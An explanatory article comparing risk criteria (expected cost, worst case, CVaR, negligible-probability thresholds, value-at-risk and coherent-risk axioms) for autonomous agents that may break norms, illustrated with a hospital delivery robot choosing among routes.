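# Risk criteria for autonomous agents that may violate norms: expected cost, worst case, tail average and negligible-probability thresholds

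## Norms, uncertain outcomes and the cost of a violation

Autonomous agents, such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and software assistants that act with little supervision, have tasks to carry out and rules to follow. Rules such as "do not injure people" or "keep the rooms clean" are called norms. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, describe norms as expected standards of behaviour and social interaction, which includes legal duties, moral prohibitions and ordinary manners. Often an agent cannot be certain of obeying all its norms, whatever it does. It then needs a risk criterion, which is a rule for comparing courses of action that might break different norms, with different probabilities and consequences. Roboticists, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several, and they give different answers even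 in very simple cases.

### Why an agent may be unable to comply

Sometimes the norms conflict. Kasenberg and colleagues describe a robot shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. One norm requires the robot to bring back everything the person wants, and another forbids it from leaving with goods it has not paid for. It has only enough money for one item, so it will break a norm whatever it does. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, consider such conflicts closer to the rule than the exception in everyday human life, so an agent that works among people is likely to face them.

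In other cases the norms are compatible, but the agent cannot be sure what its actions will cause. A robot whose only norm is "do not injure people" faces no norm conflict, but it cannot guarantee compliance if its brakes sometimes slip on a wet floor. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, defines a norm conflict as a situation in which the probability of obeying every norm at once is zero. In most practical decisions, that probability is above zero but below one.

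Conflict and uncertainty also occur together. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a self-driving car on a highway where the limit is 65 miles per hour but most people drive at 80. The car can keep to the limit or keep up with the traffic, and either choice may raise the chance of an accident. An agent may also be unsure which norms are in force. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) points out that many norms apply only under certain conditions, and that the agent may have false beliefs about whether those conditions hold. It therefore distinguishes the best decision given the agent's beliefs from the best decision given the actual facts.

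When every available plan breaks a norm, the agent has to judge how bad each one is. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) criticises an earlier design with a "risky" mode for emergencies, in which the planner compared rule-breaking plans only by their length. The paper proposes penalties instead, because slight speeding and driving past a stopped school bus can rank equally when only length counts.

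### A robot, its plan and its runs

Hospitals already use robots to carry specimens to the laboratory, as the news site PYMNTS reported in *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026). Suppose one such robot has to take a blood sample from a ward to the laboratory. Its two norms are not to injure people and to deliver the sample within twenty minutes.

The standard model for a problem like this is the Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step. It consists of the situations (states) the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, and, for each action, the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

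At the ward door the robot can take either the service passage or the main corridor. The service passage is always empty but slow, so the sample arrives late. The main corridor stays clear with probability 0.98, and the sample arrives on time. With probability 0.02 someone steps out of a room, and the robot brakes. Braking works 95 times in 100, and the robot still arrives on time. In the other 5 cases it hits and injures the person.

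A plan, called a policy in the technical literature, specifies what the agent does in each situation it may meet. "Take the main corridor, and brake if someone steps out" is a plan rather than a fixed route because it covers contingencies. One journey under a plan is a run, and the same plan can produce very different runs. The probability that a run under the corridor plan ends in an injury is the product of the probabilities along the path, 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one run in a thousand.

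The model assumes that these probabilities are known, which is a strong assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) limits clear cases of known probability to textbook devices such as fair dice and coins; elsewhere, treating a probability as known is a deliberate simplification. Kasenberg and Scheutz also acknowledge that an agent rarely has complete knowledge of how its actions change the world. The hospital's engineers would have to watch a thousand journeys through the corridor to expect one injury, and one injury would be weak evidence of whether the true probability was 0.001 or 0.003. Most of the comparisons between criteria set aside this difficulty, which matters most for criteria that depend heavily on rare events.

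### Violation cost

To compare runs, the designer needs a number, called the violation cost, that measures how badly the agent violated the norms in each run. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), which introduced a widely used format for specifying the norms of self-driving cars, treats each rule as a function that scores a completed run by how much it violates that rule. A score of zero means full compliance.

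The cost of a violation has no single natural unit. Wongpiromsarn measures a collision by the square of the speed at impact and a lane-keeping violation by the distance the car strays from its lane. In Kasenberg, the cost is roughly the smallest number of time steps that one would have to delete from the run for the norm to hold in what remains, with later steps counting for less. In the shopping example, it is the number of stolen objects. Each choice involves a judgment about how bad different violations are. Squaring the speed makes a collision at 10 metres per second four times as bad as one at 5, while a count of time steps would not distinguish the two.

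The violation cost of a run is not known until the run ends. Until then it is a random quantity with a distribution, which lists the values the cost might take and the probability of each. Each plan has its own distribution, so an agent choosing between plans is choosing between distributions.

Such a distribution depends on both the probability of a violation and its severity, and an action can reduce one while increasing the other. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a car approaching pedestrians on a pavement. If the car holds its speed, a pedestrian ends up in its path with probability 0.001, and the collision has a cost of 225. If it slows gently, the collision has a lower cost of 175, but some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross, so the probability rises tenfold to 0.01.

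The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on risk lists several technical meanings of the word, among them the probability of an unwanted event and the product of that probability and the event's severity. The product has been standard in much risk analysis since a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The European Union's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as "the combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no formula for combining them.

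A risk criterion must weigh how good or bad the outcomes are as well as how probable they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells a case by Frank Jackson in which a physician, Jill, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She should plainly prescribe A, even though B has an even chance of being the ideal treatment and A has none. If a complete cure is worth 100, a partial one 90 and death −100, then B averages 0 and A averages 90.

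The hospital robot would make the same mistake if it chose the plan most likely to avoid any violation. The main corridor involves no violation 999 times in 1,000, while the service passage always involves at least one, so the robot would take the corridor however severe the possible injury.

### Weights and ranks

Some norms matter more than others, and designers can express this in two ways. One is to give each norm a numerical weight and add up the weights of the violations. If a late sample has a weight of 1 and an injury has a weight of 1,000, a thousand late samples are as bad as one injury. Kasenberg and Scheutz simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot in which the norm against injuring people has a weight of 40,000 and the norm of keeping rooms clean has a weight of 1.

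Many people find any such rate objectionable. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, note that if an injury has a value of −10 and a death −100, ten injuries equal a death, which is counterintuitive. A designer can pick other numbers, but as long as the costs are added together, some number of injuries will equal a death.

The other way is to rank the norms. The agent compares plans on the highest norm first and looks at the next norm only to break a tie, so no improvement on a lower norm, however large, can make up for a loss on a higher one. For two norms, a plan's violations can be written as a pair (*a*, *b*), with the higher norm first. Then (*a*₁, *b*₁) is better than (*a*₂, *b*₂) if *a*₁ < *a*₂, or if *a*₁ = *a*₂ and *b*₁ < *b*₂. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way.

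Real systems often combine weights and priorities. Kasenberg and colleagues give each norm both. The agent uses the weights to trade off norms of equal priority, but never trades off norms of different priority. In the shopping example, the norm against stealing has the higher priority, so the robot pays for the glasses and leaves the watch. Rulebooks also allow some norms to be left unranked relative to each other. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a designer may decline to rank the safety of property above or below the safety of animals, or to treat them as equal.

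When outcomes are certain, giving a norm a large enough weight can have the same effect as ranking it first. If lateness can never cost more than 50 in one run, an injury at 1,000 outweighs any delay, just as it would if "do not injure people" ranked first. When outcomes are uncertain, the two methods can lead to different choices. A 0.001 chance of injury adds 1 to the average cost, so a robot that minimises the weighted average will take the main corridor to avoid a delay that costs 2. A robot that ranks the norms, and compares plans first by their chance of injury, will take the service passage, even if the sample then arrives a day late and useless. If every useful action carried some remote chance of injury, this robot might do nothing at all.

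### Equal averages, different distributions

With the weights 1 and 1,000, the robot's two plans look like this:

- Service passage: a cost of 1 in every run.
- Main corridor: a cost of 0 in 999 runs out of 1,000, and a cost of 1,000 in the remaining run.

Both plans average exactly 1 per run, so the average alone gives no reason to prefer either, although one regularly produces a few late samples and the other has a near-perfect record but occasionally injures someone. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) likewise criticizes the average violation rate as a measure of trained agents, because it cannot distinguish an agent that is always nearly free of violations from one that is usually perfect and occasionally catastrophic.

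Two options can have the same expected value but very different risks, even when no outcome is rare. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two bets on a fair coin. The first pays 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The second pays 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Each is worth 4.5 on average, but hardly anyone would regard them as equivalent.

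To rank its plans, an agent must reduce each plan's distribution of violation cost to a single number. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, define a risk metric as a mapping from a random cost to a real number, and remark that roboticists had given little attention to what makes a metric good. The agent might minimise the average cost, the worst possible cost, or the average over some share of the worst cases. It might also first discard any violation that is improbable enough. Where norms are ranked instead of weighted, each norm has its own distribution, so the choice of metric arises for each one. Wongpiromsarn accordingly lets the designer choose a different measure for every rule.

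Part of the answer is ethical, because the choice determines who bears which risks. If the robot uses the service passage, many patients each wait a little longer for a result. If it uses the main corridor, those patients get their results sooner, but the people walking there are put in danger, and they may have no sample in the robot and have not agreed to the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on risk gives a starker example. One option exposes one person to a 0.9 probability of death, and the other exposes a hundred people to a probability of 0.01 each. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.9 and 1 respectively, so a decision-maker who minimises expected deaths must choose the first option and place nearly the whole burden on one person.

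It is also unclear whose attitude to risk the agent should have. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two models. An agent might act as its user's proxy and copy the user's willingness to take risks, or it might be more like an off-the-shelf tool, with an attitude that its developers set or tightly limit. The passer-by in the corridor has no direct say under either model. A risk criterion cannot fix this by itself, because it is applied to a violation cost that may already leave out who suffers the injuries and who consented.

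The average cost of a long run is the sum of the average costs of its steps. A planner can therefore start from the end, work out the best action in each late state, and use the results to find the best action in the states before. Other measures generally can't be split up by step in this way. Wongpiromsarn notes that existing planning algorithms for rulebooks carry over to uncertain outcomes only when the measure is an average and the violations add up along the way. This convenience probably explains some of the average's popularity. According to Kolker and colleagues, most existing work on machine ethics either assumes that the effects of actions are certain or maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes.

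## Four criteria applied to one choice

Suppose the hospital robot now has a more urgent sample to carry. Its designers have put every possible violation on one cost scale, where a late delivery scores 5. Three routes would get the sample there in time. The robot can also stay where it is, but then a porter will deliver the sample late.

- Route A crosses the main entrance hall. With probability 0.001 (0.1%) the robot knocks someone over and injures them badly, at a cost of 3,000.
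- Route B crosses a waiting room. With probability 0.02 (2%) the robot bruises someone, at a cost of 50.
- Route C follows a narrow ward corridor. With probability 0.9 someone has to step aside for the robot, a small discourtesy that costs 2. With probability 0.0001 (0.01%) the robot runs over a foot, at a cost of 100.
- Option D is to stay put, at a certain cost of 5.

A run in which none of this happens has a cost of 0. The example is invented, and its numbers make each criterion lead to a different choice. It assumes that the designers weight the norms instead of ranking them.

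### The four definitions

Let *Z* be the violation cost of a run, and suppose that a plan leads to the costs *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₙ with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. The expected cost is the sum of the costs, each multiplied by its probability:

E(*Z*) = *p*₁*z*₁ + *p*₂*z*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*z*ₙ

Route C has an expected cost of 0.9 × 2 + 0.0001 × 100 = 1.81. Route A comes to 3, Route B to 1 and staying put to 5, so a robot that minimises expected cost takes Route B. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, call this approach risk-neutral. They also point out that the probability of an event is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A robot that minimises only its chance of committing any violation is therefore also minimising an average, and it would take Route A.

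The worst-case cost is the highest cost that has any positive probability:

worst case = max { *z*ᵢ : *p*ᵢ > 0 }

This is 3,000 for Route A, 50 for Route B, 100 for Route C and 5 for staying put, so the robot stays put.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst share of runs, where the size of that share is the tail level, α. For 100,000 runs under the same plan, the CVaR at 5% is the average cost of the 5,000 costliest runs. On Route A, those runs include 100 serious injuries and 4,900 runs in which nothing happened, so the CVaR is 100 × 3,000 / 5,000 = 60. On Route B, they include 2,000 bruises, and the CVaR is 20. Route C's CVaR is about 2.2. Staying put costs 5 in every run, so its CVaR is 5 at any tail level. The robot takes Route C because it has the lowest CVaR.

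The last criterion has a negligible-probability threshold, *t*. The robot leaves out every outcome with a probability below *t* and averages the rest. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* calls this "truncated" expected value maximisation. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, gives a formula that also rescales the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to 1. For costs it becomes:

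truncated average = (sum of *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢ over outcomes with *p*ᵢ ≥ *t*) / (sum of *p*ᵢ over the same outcomes)

Smith's own theory sorts risks by how abnormal they would be, meaning how much special explanation they would need, but the arithmetic is the same. A threshold of 0.2% excludes the serious injury on Route A, leaving a cost of 0, and the injured foot on Route C, leaving 1.8 (1.8002 after rescaling). Routes B and D keep their averages of 1 and 5, so the robot takes Route A.

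| Option | Expected cost | Worst case | CVaR at 5% | Average, ignoring outcomes below 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: entrance hall | 3 | 3,000 | 60 | 0 |
| B: waiting room | 1 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| C: ward corridor | 1.81 | 100 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| D: stay put | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lowest | B | D | C | A |

### Calculating CVaR

The figure of 2.2 for Route C needs careful calculation because the worst 5% of runs includes only part of one outcome's probability. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this case. Restated for costs, the formula adds outcomes in descending order of cost until their total probability reaches α, counting only as much of the last outcome's probability as is needed to get there.

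On Route C the costliest outcome is the injured foot, with probability 0.0001. That leaves 0.05 − 0.0001 = 0.0499 to fill. The next outcome, someone stepping aside, has a probability of 0.9, far more than enough, so only 0.0499 of it counts:

CVaR at 5% = (0.0001 × 100 + 0.0499 × 2) / 0.05 = 0.1098 / 0.05 = 2.196

A common shorthand describes CVaR as the average cost beyond the value-at-risk. Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the smallest cost that a run exceeds with probability at most α:

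VaR at level α = min { *z* : P(*Z* > *z*) ≤ α }

The shorthand can be very inaccurate when a plan has only a few possible costs. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that it works as intended only for continuous costs. Route A's VaR at 5% is 0, because the route costs more than 0 only once in a thousand runs. The average of all costs above 0 is 3,000 and the average of all costs of 0 or more is 3, but the correct tail average is 60.

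Akella and colleagues use a definition that avoids the problem:

CVaR at level α = the minimum over *z* of [ *z* + E(max(*Z* − *z*, 0)) / α ]

The minimum occurs when *z* is the value-at-risk, which is 2 for Route C. The injured foot is the only outcome with a higher cost, and it exceeds 2 by 98. The formula gives 2 + 0.0001 × 98 / 0.05 = 2.196 again.

A planner needs the whole distribution for these calculations. Trinh and colleagues start from Monte-Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures and usually stores only an average for each action it tries. Their versions store a distribution for each action instead, so the planner can compute a CVaR.

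Authors also disagree about what α stands for. Wongpiromsarn writes α = 0.9 for the average over the worst 10%, where others would write α = 0.1. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the CVaR of an agent's total safety cost instead of the expected total, and it switches from one convention to the other within a few lines. If α is the share of worst cases, "CVaR at 5%" means the average over the worst 5%.

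### Changing the tail level

At α = 1 the worst share is all of the runs, so CVaR equals the expected cost. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst case. In between, the robot's choice depends on α:

| Tail level α | A | B | C | D | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1 | 1.81 | 5 | B |
| 50% | 6 | 2 | 2.02 | 5 | B |
| 20% | 15 | 5 | 2.05 | 5 | C |
| 5% | 60 | 20 | 2.20 | 5 | C |
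| 1% | 300 | 50 | 2.98 | 5 | C |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 | 11.8 | 5 | D |

The robot takes Route B when α is above about 0.495, takes Route C when α is between about 0.0033 and 0.495, and stays put when α is below about 0.0033. The CVaR of Route B is 1/α when α is at least 0.02, and the CVaR of Route C is 2 + 0.0098/α when α is between 0.0001 and 0.9001. These are equal when 0.9902/α = 2, which gives α ≈ 0.495. The CVaRs of Route C and staying put are equal when 0.0098/α = 3, which gives α ≈ 0.0033.

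The middle range is wide enough to include tail levels of 1%, 5% and 10%. The robot takes Route C at all three, so a designer need not choose between them. The robot does not take Route A at any tail level, because Route A's CVaR is always higher than Route B's.

The lower switching point is much less reliable than the upper one because it depends entirely on the estimated chance of running over a foot. If that chance is actually 0.1%, ten times the estimate, the switching point rises about tenfold, to roughly 0.033. A robot using CVaR at 1% should then stay put. At 5%, Route C remains the best choice unless the true chance is at least about fifteen times the estimate.

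The preferred action also switches in Wongpiromsarn's example of the car near pedestrians. On the collision rule, holding speed has the lower expected cost, 0.225 against 1.75, while slowing gently has the lower worst case. Under CVaR, slowing is better only when the average covers less than about the worst 0.13% of cases. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every risk measure and every level of acceptable risk. The car has two other options, braking hard to a stop and swerving a metre out of its lane. Neither risks a collision, but they incur costs under lower-ranked rules about lane-keeping, traffic flow and comfort.

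### What each criterion leaves out

**Expected cost.** Halving a harm's probability while doubling its cost leaves the expected cost unchanged. Route A's one-in-a-thousand injury therefore counts the same as a certain cost of 3, or a one-in-a-million disaster with a cost of 3 million. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to ride in an autonomous car if told that, on average, it does not crash.

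A designer who wants more caution can keep using the average and raise the costs of severe outcomes. If a bruise costs 100 instead of 50, Route B's average cost rises to 2 and the robot takes Route C, just as it does with CVaR at 5%. Majumdar and Pavone warn that this can turn into "cost function hacking". The designer would have picked 100 to get a particular choice rather than to record how bad a bruise is, and it might have odd effects on the next errand.

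Under the **worst-case** criterion, an outcome's probability does not matter as long as it is above zero. The robot would refuse Route C even if the chance of running over a foot were one in a billion. According to Majumdar and Pavone, an autonomous car whose goal was never to crash "would never leave the garage". Akella and colleagues describe a rescue robot that has to cross rubble and may find no acceptable path if it plans for the worst case.

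Under this criterion, the robot stays put only when the designer has given inaction a low cost. Here, a late sample costs only 5. If the patient might die without the result, and the cost of lateness were 200, the robot would take Route B, whose worst case is 50.

When a planner estimates the worst case by simulation, a single sample can also change its choice. *RCSP* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, compares the mean, the single worst simulated future and CVaR as ways to score a robot's next command. It rejects the single worst future because one improbable or noisy sample can dominate the score. Suppose the hospital robot simulates Route C 1,000 times. There is about a 90% chance that no simulation includes running over a foot, and the worst cost found is then 2. If one simulation does include it, the worst cost rises to 100, and the robot switches from Route C to staying put. The same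 simulated accident raises the estimated CVaR at 5% only from 2 to 3.96, which is still below 5.

Simulation can also underestimate risk, and CVaR does not correct for this. There is about a 37% chance that no one gets hurt in any of 1,000 simulated runs of Route A. The most dangerous route would then appear to have zero cost under all four criteria.

**CVaR.** Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, describes CVaR as the expected value under the most pessimistic probabilities one can get without multiplying any of the original ones by more than 1/α. At a tail level α of 5%, the limit is a factor of 20. The chance of injury on Route A would rise from 0.1% to 2%, which gives a CVaR of 0.02 × 3,000 = 60. On Route B, the chance of a bruise would rise from 2% to 40%, which gives 20. On Route C, the chance of an injured foot would rise from 0.01%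 to 0.2%, and someone would have to step aside in all the other runs, which gives 0.002 × 100 + 0.998 × 2 = 2.196.

CVaR at 5% magnifies the probability of the worst outcomes by a large but limited factor, so a sufficiently improbable harm still counts for little. It therefore rules out Route A but allows Route C, despite the small chance of an injured foot. A worst-case planner in effect treats the worst outcome as certain.

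CVaR at 5% leaves out all but the worst 5% of runs. Suppose the hospital widens the ward corridor, and the chance that someone has to step aside falls from 90% to 10%. The expected cost of Route C falls from 1.81 to 0.21, but its CVaR stays at 2.196, because there are still enough runs in which someone steps aside to fill the worst 5%. Within the tail, CVaR is an average, so it trades probability against severity exactly as expected cost does. A 1% chance of a cost of 300 gives a CVaR of 60, the same as Route A. These results are for a single choice, and a long sequence of decisions raises further difficulties.

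**Negligible-probability threshold.** If an outcome's probability is below the threshold, its severity makes no difference. The injury on Route A could cost 3,000 or 3 billion, and the robot would still count it as 0. Supporters of such thresholds accept this. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* proposes reducing very small probabilities to zero "regardless of the utilities associated with those possibilities", and Smith concedes that some extremely severe possibilities can fall below the threshold. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect.

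The threshold also makes the scores jump. If the chance of injury on Route A were 0.19%, the robot would ignore it and take that route. At 0.2%, the injury would count in full, at 0.002 × 3,000 = 6, and Route A would go from the best of the four options to the worst. The choice also depends on where the threshold is set. With a threshold of 0.1% or lower, the robot counts the injury on Route A and takes Route B. With a threshold above 2%, it ignores the bruises on Route B too, and the two routes tie at 0. Under CVaR, small changes in the tail level or in a probability change the scores only gradually, although the choice can still switch.

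### Ignored outcomes, chance constraints and value-at-risk

Ignoring improbable outcomes is easy to confuse with two other methods that also use a small probability to leave out something rare. One is a chance constraint, which limits the total probability of some unwanted event. The other is choosing the plan with the lowest value-at-risk. The three methods can give very different results.

A further route shows the difference. Route E passes twenty doors. At each door there is a 0.1% chance that the robot will seriously injure someone coming out, and never more than one such accident in a run. The costs vary slightly with the position of the door, from 3,001 to 3,020. The total chance of a serious injury is 2%. Here are the results when each method uses a probability of 0.2%:

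| Option | Average, ignoring single outcomes below 0.2% | Is the chance of injury at most 0.2%? | Value-at-risk at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes (0.1%) | 0 |
| B | 1 | No (2%) | 50 |
| C | 1.8 | Yes (0.01%) | 2 |
| D | 5 | Yes (0%) | 5 |
| E | 0 | No (2%) | 3,018 |

A robot that applies the probability threshold to each outcome separately assigns Route E a cost of zero, because each of the twenty accidents falls below the threshold. If the accidents all cost exactly 3,000 and the designer counted them as one outcome, that outcome would have a probability of 2% and the route's expected cost would be 60. The result depends on how finely the designer divides the possible outcomes.

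In an extreme case from Pruss (2022), a lottery pays a whole number of dollars, drawn at random from −1 up to some very large number. The lottery is clearly worth playing, but each prize has such a tiny probability that someone who ignores improbable outcomes would ignore them all. Pruss considers ignoring outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold, but objects that this does not settle which outcomes to ignore first. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) attributes the problem to applying the threshold to individual outcomes. A rule that applies to sets of outcomes does not have this problem.

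A chance constraint applies to a set of outcomes, since it limits the total probability of an event such as "the robot injures someone". *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) uses the example of a racing car that has to reach the goal as fast as possible while keeping the probability of hitting a wall below 0.1% over the whole race. The planner divides the 0.1% among the problem's separate constraints, so ten constraints with equal shares would get 0.01% each. A driver who instead ignored every risk below 0.1% could take ten risks of 0.09%, for a total of about 0.9%.

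A chance constraint only sorts plans into acceptable and unacceptable, so the robot needs another criterion to choose among the acceptable ones. If it minimises expected cost among Route A, Route C and staying put, it takes Route C. If its aim is to arrive as early as possible, it may well take Route A, where injuries are rare enough to satisfy the constraint. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for costs that vary widely, because the constraint doesn't depend on how far a cost exceeds the limit.

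Value-at-risk gives each plan a cost, which the robot can use to rank the plans. Simeone proves a result that, put in terms of costs, makes VaR the lowest worst case possible after setting aside outcomes with a total probability of at most α. To reach it, the robot removes the costliest outcomes first, which is one way to settle the order that Pruss found missing. On Route E, a robot using VaR at 0.2% can set aside the accidents at the two most expensive doors, which leaves 3,018 as the highest cost.

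A limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint. Requiring the VaR at level α to be at most 0 means requiring the probability of any positive cost to be at most α. Wongpiromsarn notes this equivalence for the car near pedestrians, where limiting the VaR of collisions to 0 allows a collision probability of up to 0.001.

VaR therefore has the same weakness as the chance constraint. As Simeone puts it, VaR limits how often failures happen but not how bad they are. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers for a robot. One costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The other costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. At a level of 30%, the first has a VaR of 2 and the second has a VaR of 1.99, so a robot that minimises VaR accepts a 20% chance of losing 10 billion to lower its VaR by 0.01. A robot that minimises CVaR would choose the first controller.

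For this reason some engineers start with a chance constraint and then tighten it. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes the constraint as a limit on VaR and then replaces VaR with CVaR. Because CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same level, any plan that meets the new limit also meets the original one. Route A shows that the reverse is not true, since at the 0.2% level its VaR is 0 but its CVaR is 1,500. But a strict CVaR limit can be too demanding. The paper notes that requiring zero risk at every step may leave the vehicle with no permissible action, so it lets the controller exceed the limit at a penalty.

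## What the axioms of risk measurement show, for one decision and for many

Worked examples can show that two criteria disagree, but not which to trust, because someone can always invent another example with different numbers. Majumdar and Pavone take a more general approach, borrowed from finance. They list properties, called axioms, that any sensible measure of a robot's risk should have, and check which measures have them.

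A hypothetical Robot Certification Agency gives the axioms a concrete meaning. It requires each robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. The robot's risk is the size of this deposit, written ρ(*Z*) for a random cost *Z*.

### The six axioms

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of 100 raises the deposit by exactly 100. In general, ρ(*Z* + *c*) = ρ(*Z*) + *c*.
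- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit. In general, ρ(β*Z*) = βρ(*Z*) for any β ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is at most the sum of their separate deposits, so ρ(*Z* + *Z*′) ≤ ρ(*Z*) + ρ(*Z*′).
- Comonotone additivity: if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals the sum, with no discount.
- Law invariance: only the costs and their probabilities matter. If rain and sunshine are equally likely, a robot that costs 1 in sunshine and 10 in rain needs the same deposit as one that costs 10 in sunshine and 1 in rain.

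Measures that satisfy the first four axioms are called coherent risk measures. According to Akella and colleagues, they come from work on financial risk by Artzner and co-authors. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value-at-risk, which is not coherent, with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

| Measure | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | None |
| Worst case | None |
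| CVaR | None |
| Value-at-risk | Subadditivity |
| Standard semi-deviation | Comonotone additivity |
| Entropic risk | Positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
| Mean-variance | Monotonicity, positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |

Expected cost, worst case and CVaR satisfy every axiom, so the axioms give no basis for choosing among them. The axioms are more useful for excluding other measures.

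The mean-variance measure, which is popular in robotics, adds a multiple of the variance to the expected cost. Majumdar and Pavone say it satisfies only law invariance, but it also satisfies translation invariance, since a fixed extra cost does not change the variance. Its serious flaw is that it violates monotonicity. In their example, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four circumstances. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but its costs are more spread out. With a multiplier of 1, it scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, while the second scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375, so a robot minimizing this measure would pick the second.

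Value-at-risk fails only subadditivity, but that failure can let an owner avoid a deposit by registering robots separately. Suppose two robots each have an independent 3% chance of an accident that costs 100. At the 5% level, each has a value-at-risk of 0, so the agency asks for no deposit. Together, they have a 5.91% chance of at least one accident, so their combined value-at-risk is 100. With CVaR at 5%, each robot needs a deposit of 60 and the pair needs 101.8, which is less than the sum of 120.

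### CVaR as protection against wrong probabilities

Every coherent risk measure has the same mathematical form:

ρ(*Z*) = the maximum of E*ₚ*(*Z*) over all probability distributions *p* in a set *P*

Expected cost, worst case and CVaR can each be pictured as the highest expected cost that an adversary can produce by choosing probabilities from a permitted set. The measures differ only in what the set contains. For the expected cost, it contains only the designer's own estimates. For the worst case, it contains every distribution over the outcomes that the designer considers possible. For CVaR, it contains the distributions described earlier, in which no probability is more than 1/α times the original. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) calls 1/α the perturbation budget.

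CVaR therefore also protects against underestimated probabilities. If the hospital's engineers have underestimated the chance of each accident by a factor of no more than 20, the true expected cost cannot exceed the CVaR at 5%. But the adversary can only multiply probabilities, so an accident that the engineers gave a probability of zero stays at zero, and CVaR offers no protection against kinds of accident that nobody thought of.

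A second theorem shows that every measure satisfying all six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail levels. A designer who accepts the axioms therefore has only the weights left to choose. Even a small weight on the tail can change the decision. In the four-route example, a robot that mixes expected cost with CVaR at 5% switches from the waiting room to the ward corridor once the weight on CVaR reaches about 4.4%.

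### Costs that are not money

Majumdar and Pavone first assume that costs are in money. Without that assumption, the deposit no longer makes literal sense, and several axioms lose their justification. Monotonicity and law invariance only require the designer to say which outcomes are worse and which are equally bad, but the other four axioms involve adding or multiplying costs. Adding two repair bills gives the cost of both repairs, whereas adding injuries to two different people gives a total that no single person bears.

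Harms may, for instance, be worse when they happen together. Suppose two robots each have an independent 1% chance of injuring someone, at a cost of 1,000. Two injuries at once would overwhelm the emergency team, so the designer gives that outcome a cost of 5,000 instead of 2,000. Each robot alone has an expected cost of 10, which adds up to 20 for the two, but the pair has an expected cost of 0.0198 × 1,000 + 0.0001 × 5,000 = 20.3. Strictly, this breaks no axiom, because the cost of the pair is no longer the sum of the two costs. But running the robots together is now riskier than running them apart, even when risk is measured by expected cost.

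Some people hold instead that harms to different people do not add up, and that only the worst harm to any one person counts. The guarantee against extra risk still holds on this view, since the larger of two harms is never more than their sum. But the lesson of comonotone additivity no longer applies. If two robots always injure one person each in the same runs, the pair scores no worse than one robot alone.

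The argument for subadditivity also depends on hedging, the idea that one robot can make up for another's failure, for example by delivering a sample when the other breaks down. But a nurse who walks past unharmed does not make up for an injured patient. Majumdar and Pavone have doubts about the two additivity axioms for a different reason. A humanoid robot may have one penalty for tilting its torso and another for looking away from its target, and it makes little sense to ask how risky each would be on its own. They think the other four axioms apply to practically any robot.

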